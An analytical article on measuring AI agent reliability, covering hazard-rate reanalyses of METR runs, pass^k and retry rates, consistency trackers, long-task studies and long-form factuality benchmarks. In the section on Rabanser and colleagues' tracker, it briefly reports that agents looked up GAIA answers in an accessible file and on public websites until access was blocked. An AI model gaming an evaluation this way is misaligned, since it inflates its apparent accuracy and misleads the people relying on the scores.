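With a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a task shorter than two hours. In the pooling example above, two runs on a 90-minute task both succeed 40% of the time, the same rate as one run on a three-hour task. This comparison correctly indicates a constant hazard, while the pooled curve suggests a falling one.

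The next table takes an agent whose success curve has a slope of 0.8 and looks at tasks as long as its 50% horizon.

| Hazard within each task | k | Chance that two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 43% |
| Each task always passed or always failed | no limit | 50% |

The first two rows are so close that distinguishing them would require a large number of tasks. Zhao also proves a version of the result that doesn't assume the Weibull form. If the average hazard so far never increases during a task, the equivalent single task must be at least twice as long. A clearly smaller factor is therefore evidence against both a constant and a falling hazard.

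### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied this method to METR's two released sets of individual runs, one for the original suite and one for Time Horizon 1.1. Leaving aside methods that Zhao excludes from the formal evidence, no analysis of any model gave a 95% interval for k entirely below 1. The runs therefore don't support a falling hazard, but Zhao rightly adds that failing to detect one isn't evidence that there is none.

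Zhao defines frontier models in this analysis as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. In the main analysis, the interval for k was entirely above 1, which indicates a rising hazard, for all five frontier models on the original suite and nine of ten on the newer one. For Claude Opus 4.6, k is estimated at about 1.9, with an interval from 1.1 to 3.4, even though the slope of its success curve is only about 0.6. At that value of k, two runs on a one-hour task both succeed about as often as one run on an 87-minute task.

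Zhao describes a similar result from Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who calculated the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. This length was on average about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on the original suite and 2.4 times shorter on the newer one. With a constant hazard it would be four times shorter.

The frontier result depends on which tasks it includes. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten frontier models on the newer suite had an interval for k entirely above 1, and only three of the five on the original suite did. Across all models on the newer suite, the typical estimate of k was 1.5 for the full set of tasks, 1.3 for the timed tasks, and about 1 for tasks whose length was an expert's guess. Both subsets are closer to a constant hazard than the full set, so some of the apparent rise may come from combining tasks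 whose lengths METR obtained in different ways. However, the sets of models differ slightly, and Zhao couldn't identify the cause.

Runs that METR launched together may also agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a fault in shared equipment, and this agreement would make the hazard appear to rise. Comparing only runs from different batches avoids the problem. The result still held for all five frontier models on the original suite, but for only three of the five models with enough data on the newer one. Random errors in the human times, by contrast, probably hide a rising hazard. Zhao also did not correct for the large number of intervals.

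Even if the estimates are right, k above 1 need not mean that an agent gets worse as it works. Suppose an agent is capable of 80% of one-hour tasks and 64% of two-hour tasks, and on those tasks has a 90% chance of getting through each hour without a slip. Two runs on the same one-hour task would both succeed 65% of the time, but one run on a two-hour task would succeed only 52% of the time. Zhao's method would show a rising hazard, even though the agent slips at a constant rate and the additional failures come from tasks beyond its abilities. The example violates the assumption that difficulty is unrelated to length, but that assumption seems doubtful for real software work.

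*The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*, an anonymous paper under review at ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, reaches a similar conclusion. According to Zhao, it also uses METR's repeated runs, but estimates how difficulty varies between tasks without assuming a particular distribution. The corrected shapes are again above 1. Because both analyses use the same data, their agreement is more a check on the method than separate evidence.

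The submission acknowledges that if the hazard on a task grows as a power of the task's total length, comparisons between tasks measure the sum of that power and the true shape. For example, an agent with a constant hazard within each task (a true shape of 1) would appear to have a shape of 1.5 if the hazard were proportional to the square root of the task's length. According to the submission, data of this form can't show whether difficulty is unrelated to length.

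### When the start of a long task is harder

Zhao shows that the problem arises whatever formula is used. Suppose an agent completes 80% of 24-step tasks and 50% of 48-step tasks. The first half of a long task might be exactly as hard as a short task, so that the agent completes it 80% of the time and, if it does, completes the second half 62.5% of the time. Or the long task might be harder throughout, so that the agent completes each half 71% of the time. Both cases produce the same overall success rates, although the hazard rises during the long task in the first case and is the same in both halves in the second.

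Only the first case satisfies the prefix assumption, which is that the early steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao proves that if an agent's success rate on each task would never rise as the task got longer, some model that satisfies the assumption fits the final results perfectly. More runs and better statistics can't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict the same data.

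Some results would contradict the assumption, such as a higher success rate on longer tasks or certain patterns in repeated runs. For instance, if an agent always passed half of the 24-step tasks and always failed the other half, it couldn't also have an even chance on every 48-step task. Under the assumption, half of the 48-step tasks would begin with 24 steps that it never completes. But if the early steps of long tasks are harder, the success curve usually just gets steeper, which looks like a rising hazard.

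This bias appeared in Zhao's experiments with chains of sums, where the same 24 steps were harder in a longer task. In one experiment, Zhao applied the anonymous submission's method to final results at different lengths and obtained a shape of 7.5, but applying it to the steps within the longer runs gave 4.2. The hazard did rise within those runs, but final results alone exaggerated how steeply. The size of the gap is unreliable, because the method tends to overestimate the shape when it has only final results from different lengths. However, the interval from final results lay entirely above the interval from steps in only one of 240 simulated data sets that satisfied the prefix assumption.

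Nobody has tested whether METR's longer tasks are harder from the start. Some plausibly are, since a longer job may come with more instructions or more code to read. Benchmark designers could test this by including tasks of different lengths that begin with the same work, and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed point. They wouldn't have to run each task at more than one length. When Zhao repeatedly divided 100 chains at random and used only one length for each, the difference in difficulty was statistically significant in every division for one experiment and in 76% of divisions for another.

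## Whether consistency has kept up with accuracy

Repeated runs can also answer a simpler question than how the hazard changes during a task. When an agent fails, would it succeed if it tried the same task again? Average accuracy can't show this, but the retry rate, meaning the share of failures that a second attempt would fix, can:

retry rate = (pass^1 − pass^2) / (1 − pass^1)

The retry rate is the probability that one run fails and the next run on the same task succeeds, divided by the probability that a run fails. It is zero for Agent A, which always solves the same half of the tasks, and 50% for Agent B, which has an even chance of solving each task.

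### Eight attempts at customer service

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) recounts that in 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight of eight attempts, was only 25%. If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so its failures must have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

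These two figures don't determine how often a second attempt would fix a failure. GPT-4o might have solved a quarter of the tasks every time and had a 48% chance on each of the others, in which case a second attempt would fix almost half of its failures. Or it might have solved 6% of the tasks every time, never solved 30%, and had an 86% chance on each of the rest. Both cases give 61% and 25%, but in the second case, a second attempt would fix only a fifth of the failures.

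Testers should estimate pass^2 by counting pairs of successful runs, as in the formula for pass^k given earlier. Zhao notes that the formula gives an unbiased estimate if the runs are independent and there are at least k of them. Squaring the observed success rate on each task overestimates pass^2 on average. With five runs on a task that an agent passes half the time, the squared rate averages 30%, although the true chance that two runs both succeed is 25%.

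Faulty tasks can make an agent look more consistent than it is, because it will fail every time on a task with a wrong answer key. A check in 2025 found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 in their later tests.

### Agreement between METR's runs

GPT-5 always passed about a third of the METR tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and GPT-5's fitted success curve puts its chance of passing each one close to 50%. If that were its true chance on every task and the six runs on each were independent, all six would have the same result on only 3 to 5% of tasks, rather than the roughly two-thirds observed.

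GPT-5 has a 53% chance of passing all six runs of a task it passes 90% of the time, so six successes don't show that it never fails. But if it passes the tasks with mixed results half the time, and its results on the others are as uniform as they look, its retry rate is only about one in six. Near the limit of its ability, GPT-5 behaves much more like agent A than agent B.

The same tendency explains why Nguyen and Fithian found 83% agreement across METR's whole suite instead of the expected 60%. The gap is smaller than for GPT-5 because many tasks are far shorter or far longer than an agent's horizon, and runs on those would usually agree anyway. Runs launched together might share equipment faults. Zhao found no clear sign that they agreed more than runs launched at different times, but the test would usually miss a modest effect.

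Merlet Echavarría's preprint, *The reliability gap* (October 2026), expresses this agreement as a time horizon. The horizon for four successes in a row was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. If runs always agreed, the two horizons would be equal. If task length alone determined the chance of success, the horizon for four successes would be eight times shorter for an agent whose success curve had a slope of 0.8.

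A factor of 2.4 is not large compared with the growth in horizons. If the ratio stays the same, the horizon for four successes would reach today's ordinary horizon in about five and a half months, at the 131-day doubling time that METR measured for the period since 2023. An average over models can't show whether the ratio has stayed the same. Zhao's estimates for the newer suite correspond to a ratio of about 2.5 for the typical model and 2.0 for the typical frontier model, which would mean that stronger agents are slightly more consistent relative to their horizon. Zhao declines to interpret this difference because the suite covers a different part of the success curve for stronger models. These data at least show no sign that consistency has fallen behind.

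### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues are less positive, arguing that two years of model releases have greatly improved accuracy but only slightly improved reliability. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 26 τ-bench tasks and on GAIA's 165 general-assistant tasks. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the data formats, made tools fail at random, and asked each agent how confident it was after it finished.

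They calculated twelve scores, each from 0 to 1, grouped under the four parts of their definition of reliability. The method for separating reliability from accuracy differs by group.

| Part | What the scores cover | How they allow for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (four scores) | Whether runs have the same outcome, use similar actions, take them in a similar order, and cost about the same | Failing every time counts as much as succeeding every time |
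| Robustness (three) | Accuracy with tool faults, changed formats or reworded instructions | The score is a ratio to the agent's normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability (three) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and the Brier score, which combines both | The scores compare the agent's confidence with its own results |
| Safety (two) | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how much harm this does | The harm score counts only tasks where the agent broke a rule |

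The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. It excludes safety because, in an average, good results on the other measures could hide a rare disaster.

The agents on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range in accuracy from 17% to 80%, but in overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. In a linear fit across the 15 agents, reliability rises by about 0.026 for every ten percentage points of accuracy. The newest models, which include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, were all clearly more accurate than earlier ones, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

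The published scores include two corrections. The first version of the outcome-consistency formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so an agent that passed four times out of five looked as erratic as one that passed three times. Under the corrected formula, these agents score 0.36 and 0.04 respectively. The researchers also found that agents could read the GAIA answers in an accessible file and on public websites, and blocked access to both. Looking up answers makes an agent appear more accurate and probably more consistent.

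### What the overall score hides

A score of 0.72 has much less room to rise than an accuracy of 24%, so comparing the two slopes exaggerates the difference. The next table uses the tracker's figures to compare its three least accurate agents with its three most accurate.

| | Three least accurate | Three most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 79% |
| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.85 |
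| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Consistency of actions | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Consistency of cost and time | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Robustness | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Predictability | 0.49 | 0.80 |

The lag is smaller but doesn't disappear when accuracy and reliability are measured by how far they fall short of a perfect score. The failure rate falls from 76% to 21%, a factor of 3.7, while the shortfall in overall reliability falls from 0.28 to 0.15, a factor of 1.8.

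Equal weighting matters even more, because outcome consistency, the part that corresponds to slips, makes up only a ninth of the overall score. Two other parts hardly change. Robustness was close to its maximum even for weak agents. Consistency of actions is a questionable goal when a task can be done well in several ways, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it may be undesirable in open-ended creative work.

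About four-fifths of the difference in overall reliability between the two groups comes from predictability, the part that overlaps most with accuracy. An agent that always said it was certain would have a predictability score equal to its accuracy. The overall score is therefore weak evidence for or against slips having become rarer.

Rabanser and colleagues also observe that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. A simpler explanation accounts for at least part of this, since repeated failure also raises consistency scores. In Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA*, the three agents with the highest overall consistency solve only 20 to 35% of the tasks.

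### Which failures a second attempt would fix

The tracker's figures are enough to calculate the retry rate. On a task with an observed success rate of p, outcome consistency equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). With five runs, the observed value of p(1 − p) is on average a fifth too low. After correcting for this, the probability that an agent with outcome consistency C fails one run and passes the next is 5(1 − C)/16. The table gives averages for the 15 agents, grouped by accuracy.

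| Agents' accuracy | Number of agents | Fails a run | Fails two runs in a row | Fails, then succeeds | Retry rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–28% | 3 | 76% | 67% | 8.4% | 11% |
| 44–53% | 5 | 51% | 41% | 10.5% | 20% |
| 62–75% | 4 | 31% | 23% | 8.4% | 27% |
| 79–80% | 3 | 21% | 16% | 4.9% | 24% |

Between the first group and the third, repeated failures fall by two-thirds, while failures that a second attempt would fix don't fall. Over this range, the more accurate agents fail less often almost entirely because they can do more of the tasks, and fixable failures make up a growing share of those that remain. Between the third group and the fourth, both kinds of failure fall, and the fixable ones fall slightly faster, but that difference may not mean much with so few agents in each group.

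This pattern would arise even if slips were not especially hard to fix. An agent can probably do a task some of the time before it can do it every time. As agents improve, they become reliable at some of these tasks but begin to succeed occasionally at others that used to be out of reach. The number of fixable failures starts to fall only when few new tasks are coming within reach, which must eventually happen on a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks. The most accurate agents' better consistency therefore doesn't show that they would be as consistent on harder work.

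Hägele and colleagues studied the same balance in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), using the standard division of error into bias, which stays the same across repeated attempts, and variance, which changes. They call the share of error due to variance "incoherence". For tasks that an agent either passes or fails, with squared error, incoherence equals the retry rate. In every setting they tested, models' failures became more incoherent as the models spent longer reasoning or acting. The effect of scale depended on the experiment. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones their incoherence often stayed the same or rose, because bias shrank faster than variance. This fits the first three rows of the table, where repeated failures fall much faster than the rest. Incoherence can rise while both bias and variance are falling, so a more incoherent model doesn't necessarily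 make more random errors.

Rabanser and colleagues' test settings may hide some of the improvement in consistency. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever they could. This removed most of the randomness from the older models without reasoning, but users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran at the developers' default settings. In ordinary use the older models would probably have varied more from run to run, and the newer ones would compare better.

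Two benchmarks are also a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, particularly when their results differ. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers used only one harness for each benchmark, so some of the inconsistency may come from the harness rather than the model.

### Consistency on longer tasks

Neither benchmark shows whether agents become less consistent as tasks get longer. To find out, Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally between four lengths: up to five minutes of human time, five to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and over two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 runs.

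Average success with the standard harness fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 60%, 51% and 52% on the longer ones. Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability declines faster than it would if errors were independent, and they give two examples. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. They treat a task in the third group as equivalent to about four short ones, so they expected a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%, but the actual rate was 22%. Mistral Nemo also fell short of their prediction for the second group. However, most of the models did better than predicted on the third group.

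| Model | Up to 5 minutes | Predicted for 30 minutes to 2 hours | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 74% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 78% | 79% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 78% | 82% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 81% | 79% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74% | 30% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 31% | 37% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 33% | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 8% | 12% |
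| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 0.4% | 2% |

Eight of the ten models do better than predicted. The assumption of a fourfold difference in task length also favors the claim, because the shortest task in the third group takes people at least six times as long as any in the first. With a sixth power, all ten models do better than predicted. The best evidence for a steep decline comes from the tasks of five to 30 minutes, where six models fall below the square of their short-task rate. But the decline stops at two hours, and it would continue if errors were compounding.

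This doesn't show that errors are independent, because averaging over easy and hard tasks would also keep success rates above the prediction. The type of work matters too. When Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for finished subtasks, scores in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while scores in document processing only fell from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may require only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. That would explain much of the difference if success depends on the number of steps rather than on human time.

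*Beyond pass@1* also makes the theoretical claim that positively correlated errors make the chance of failing a task exponentially worse than independent errors do. For T steps with error rate ε and correlation ρ, it says the failure probability grows at least in proportion to ε × e^(ρT). No probability can keep growing like this. However the errors are related, the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances at each step. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, the chance is 39% if errors are independent and can't exceed 50% in any case, but the expression gives 148% for ρ = 0.1.

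The mistake seems to come from the derivation's use of the variance of the number of errors. Correlation does increase this variance, but a larger variance means that errors bunch together in fewer runs, which usually leaves more runs with no errors, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

The study's measure of the degree to which longer tasks "amplify" variance has a similar problem. It divides the variance in success rates among long tasks by the variance among short ones, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between runs of the same task. Agent A would have the largest possible variance between tasks, although its result on each task never changes. The four strongest models have ratios of about 2.4 to 2.6 and the others 1.3 or less, which Khanal and colleagues interpret as a sign of capability.

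Average success rates also closely predict the ratios. If a is the average, the variance is at most a(1 − a), which is small when an agent solves nearly everything or nearly nothing. GLM-4.5 Air succeeds on 91% of the two shorter groups and 73% of the two longer ones. Dividing a(1 − a) for the longer groups by a(1 − a) for the shorter ones gives 2.35, and the reported ratio is 2.37. For Qwen3 32B, both figures are 1.26. A strong model's ratio is high mostly because it failed so rarely on the short tasks.

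In a study by Khanal and colleagues, GLM-4.5 Air and MiniMax M2.5 scored 95% and 94% on the shortest tasks, but 67% and 83% on the longest. A buyer who tested only short tasks would have had no reason to prefer MiniMax. The researchers also tried a harness that let agents keep notes and showed them the notes at every turn. It didn't improve any of the ten models' partial-credit scores on longer tasks, and it lowered six of them. They think writing and rereading the notes used up steps and context the agents needed for the work.

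Some of the failures on long tasks may be due to the study's limits on each run. The software stopped a run after 70 steps, after 120,000 tokens of input, or when an agent repeated the same action three times within six steps. An agent that might have recovered from a loop with more time counts as a failure.

GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first subtask in 1% of the shortest tasks and 25% of the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 2% and 11%. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors, but an agent that never gets past the first subtask has had little chance to build on earlier mistakes. The pattern looks more like a failure of the prefix assumption, with longer tasks being harder from the beginning. The comparison is imperfect, because the first subtask of a two-hour job may be larger than that of a five-minute one.

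## Factual errors in long texts

A biography or an encyclopedia-style answer can contain dozens of factual claims, and a checker can mark each one true or false. Checking each claim is another way to score a model step by step, on requests closer to ordinary use than running totals or chains of sums. A text's factual precision is the share of its checkable claims that are true.

If a text makes 100 claims and each has a 98% chance of being true, it will contain two false claims on average. If errors are independent, its chance of containing none is only about 13%, by the p^n law.

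Independence is a poor assumption for factual errors, because models know some subjects much better than others. False claims therefore cluster in texts about obscure subjects, so more texts have no errors than the formula predicts.

### Splitting a text into claims

Most later work follows the method that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into short statements, each containing one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then checked each statement against English Wikipedia. Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 statements on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported statements with unsupported ones.

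A biography's score is the number of supported claims divided by its total number of claims. A model's score is the average over all the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which searched the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training data to 16% for those mentioned least often.

Claims that the annotators considered irrelevant also lowered the score. About 85% of Perplexity AI's relevant claims were supported, but its score was lower because it often copied irrelevant material from its search results. A true claim counts as unsupported if Wikipedia doesn't mention it, so these scores understate how much of the text was true.

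LongFact, a set of questions from 2024, extended the approach beyond biographies to other specific objects and to broad concepts. Its checker, SAFE, uses a language model to split each answer into claims, rewrite each one to make sense on its own, and discard any that are irrelevant. For each remaining claim, SAFE writes search queries, runs them on Google, and checks whether the results support it.

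Precision alone rewards a model for saying little. LongFact therefore combines it with a measure of recall, which compares the number of supported claims, S, with the number K that a reader would want:

recall = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

According to *HalluLens* (2025), Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models in the original test, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5, which corresponds to roughly 39 supported claims out of the 64 expected. The score depends heavily on K, the number of supported claims expected. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K set at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178.

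The checkers also make mistakes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three people judge 786 claims with full access to the internet. FActScore's automatic version agreed with the majority on 70% of claims and SAFE on 84%. SAFE took 28 minutes and cost about 50 cents per response. Their own checker, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search for anything it can't find there. It agreed with the majority on 89% of claims, at about a seventh of SAFE's cost.

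Counts of errors depend more on the checker than counts of correct claims do. When *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia, its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82.

### Position and length

Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, for all three models. They suggested that this may be because models start with facts that appear often in their training data, such as nationality and profession, or because early errors lead to later ones.

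Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of length by asking GPT-4o for texts of about 100 to 500 words on the same subjects. Precision in biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

Precision falls early in the text. If a longer biography is a shorter one with material added, and claims are spread evenly over the words, precision would be about 90% for the second hundred words and 89% for the next three hundred. The number of errors still keeps rising with length. A 500-word biography has about 8.6 times as many false claims as a 100-word one, because it is five times as long and the share of its claims that are false is about 1.7 times as high.

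### What causes the decline

Zhao and colleagues used biographies to test three explanations for factual errors in long texts: errors lead to more errors, a longer text is harder for the model to keep track of, or the model runs out of facts it knows well.

To check whether errors led to further errors, they first measured how strongly false claims were correlated within a text. The correlation was only about 0.1 between neighbouring claims and not significantly different from zero between claims further apart. They then altered facts in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o write the rest. The table shows the precision of each part.

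| | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opening | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Altered opening | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

The altered opening barely affected the text that followed. This was a mild test, though, because most of the claims in the altered sentence were still true and a wrong date of birth has little bearing on an actor's films. Changing the person's profession from actor to surgeon might have had a larger effect.

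In the test of the second explanation, GPT-4o wrote about a person's early life or personal life and then wrote 200 words about their career. Lengthening the first part from about 100 words to more than 400 changed the precision of the career part by no more than 0.3 percentage points. This seems to rule out length itself as the cause of a decline over 500 words, but not over much longer outputs, where Willette and colleagues found large losses on lists of records.

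The third test kept the total length the same and changed the number of topics. GPT-4o wrote either 400 words on one topic or 200 words on each of two, and Zhao and colleagues combined the results so that both versions covered the same topics equally. Precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher when the model wrote 200 words per topic. For early life and career, precision rose from 86.0% to 88.3%.

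This is about as large as the 2.3-point loss when a whole biography grows from 100 words to 200. The data therefore give much stronger support to the explanation that the model runs out of facts it knows than to the other two, but they don't show how much of the decline comes from this. The early fall also suggests that the model uses up its most familiar facts quickly, instead of becoming steadily less accurate.

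BAFE counts a claim as false when it can't find support for it, and support is harder to find for obscure details. If longer texts contain more true but obscure details, some of the apparent decline comes from BAFE marking those details as false. The experiments also used only one model.

If exhaustion is the main cause, most of these errors are closer to missing abilities than to slips, because the model is moving on to facts it hasn't learned rather than making more mistakes with facts it has.

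### When one false claim leads to another

An earlier experiment seems to show the opposite. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime or whether a series of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", before working out the answer. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 17%.

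After giving a wrong answer, the models produced false justifications for it. For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. When Zhang and colleagues asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. In separate conversations like this, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false justifications and ChatGPT identified 67%, so missing knowledge did not cause the false claims in those cases.

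The two results are compatible. A justification has to support the answer before it, so a wrong answer practically requires a false justification, but most claims in a biography don't depend on earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing in open-ended writing too, but there was little of it in the biography experiments.

Snowballing resembles self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors after seeing its own earlier ones, but in snowballing the first error also determines what the next one has to be. When asked to reason before answering, the models avoided many of the initial errors, answering every question about US senators correctly and getting at most 10% of the prime-number questions wrong. But when GPT-4 still answered incorrectly, its reasoning contained a snowballed error about 95% of the time.

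### Model size, reasoning and search

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has the most useful comparison of model sizes. OpenAI gave its models prompts from LongFact and FActScore, then had o3 list the claims in each answer and check them on the web in batches of ten. The next table shows the percentage of false claims, taken from the card's charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. GPT-5 thinking comes in three sizes, while GPT-5 main and GPT-4o answer without extended reasoning.

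| Model | Concepts, no search | Objects, no search | Biographies, no search | Biographies, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 1.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 thinking nano | 0.9 | 3.1 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 main | 0.8 | 1.3 | 6.9 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.6 | – |
| o3 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 | 9.6 | 37.7 | 5.1 |

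Model size made no clear difference on broad concepts. On biographies, the smallest GPT-5 thinking model had about twice the error rate of the largest, but the middle one matched the largest. Reasoning had no consistent effect either. Without search, o3 made four times as many errors per claim as GPT-4o on biographies, while GPT-5 thinking made fewer than GPT-5 main. How developers train a model to reason seems to matter more than whether it reasons.

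Search helped most where the models made the most errors. It reduced false claims in biographies by a factor of about four for GPT-5 thinking and o3, and seven for o4-mini. On concepts, where the models made few errors even without search, o4-mini's error rate rose slightly with search, from 2.3% to 3.1%. If errors were independent, a 100-claim biography by GPT-5 thinking would have no false claims 2% of the time without search and 37% of the time with it.

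At these rates, the checker's mistakes can matter as much as the model's. In a separate test on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's automatic grader and human reviewers agreed on only 75% of claims, although OpenAI concluded from the disagreements that the grader was usually more accurate. The differences between GPT-5 thinking and o3 are too large for grading errors to explain, but such errors could account for a difference between 0.9% and 1.1%.

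Error rates have continued to fall, though unevenly. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows* reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. But 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses contained at least one major error. GPT-5.1 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further large reduction in factual errors compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI tested both models on conversations in which users had reported a factual error, so the results don't show how often Astra makes errors in ordinary use.

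Harder questions produce much higher error rates. *HalluHard* (2026) consists of 950 conversations about law, medicine, research and coding, and counts a claim as false if its reference fails or the cited source doesn't support it. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in more than 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without. Models get references wrong especially often. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*, which reproduces part of a Nature article, reports that GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong without internet access, while only 1.4% of its claims about objects were false.

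### Knowing more or saying less

A model can improve its factual precision by learning more facts or by leaving out the ones it isn't sure of. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why both are difficult. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from many examples, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

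The argument turns writing into a classification problem. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also sort true statements from false ones, by accepting those whose probability is above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_c − V/E − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is false and err_c is its error rate when it sorts an equal mixture of true and false statements. V and E are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's total probability for the statements it accepts differs from the correct figure. For birthdays, V/E is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the model can sort them only by guessing, err_c is close to one half and nearly everything it writes about them is false.

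The bound applies to a model just after initial training, when δ is normally small. A larger model trained on the same text faces the same limit for facts that occur only once. Later training can reduce the errors by teaching the model to say it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing could only raise a model's score.

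They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, presents a later version of the argument.

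OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, can be used to distinguish how much a model knows from how often it declines to answer. The models had no web access. The figures for right and wrong answers come from the system card, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
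| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5 thinking nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% |

GPT-5 thinking mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, although it also gave slightly fewer correct ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses this comparison to show that error rates can change independently of accuracy. Accuracy depended heavily on model size, and the largest GPT-5 thinking model answered five times as many questions correctly as the smallest.

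More surprisingly, the mini model's biographies had the same share of false claims as the full model's, though it knew less than half as many SimpleQA answers. Most likely it left out more of what it didn't know. A model can choose which facts to include in a biography, but not which fact a SimpleQA question requires. This may also explain why GPT-5 thinking's error rate on biographies was less than a sixth of o3's, even though the two models knew about the same number of SimpleQA answers.

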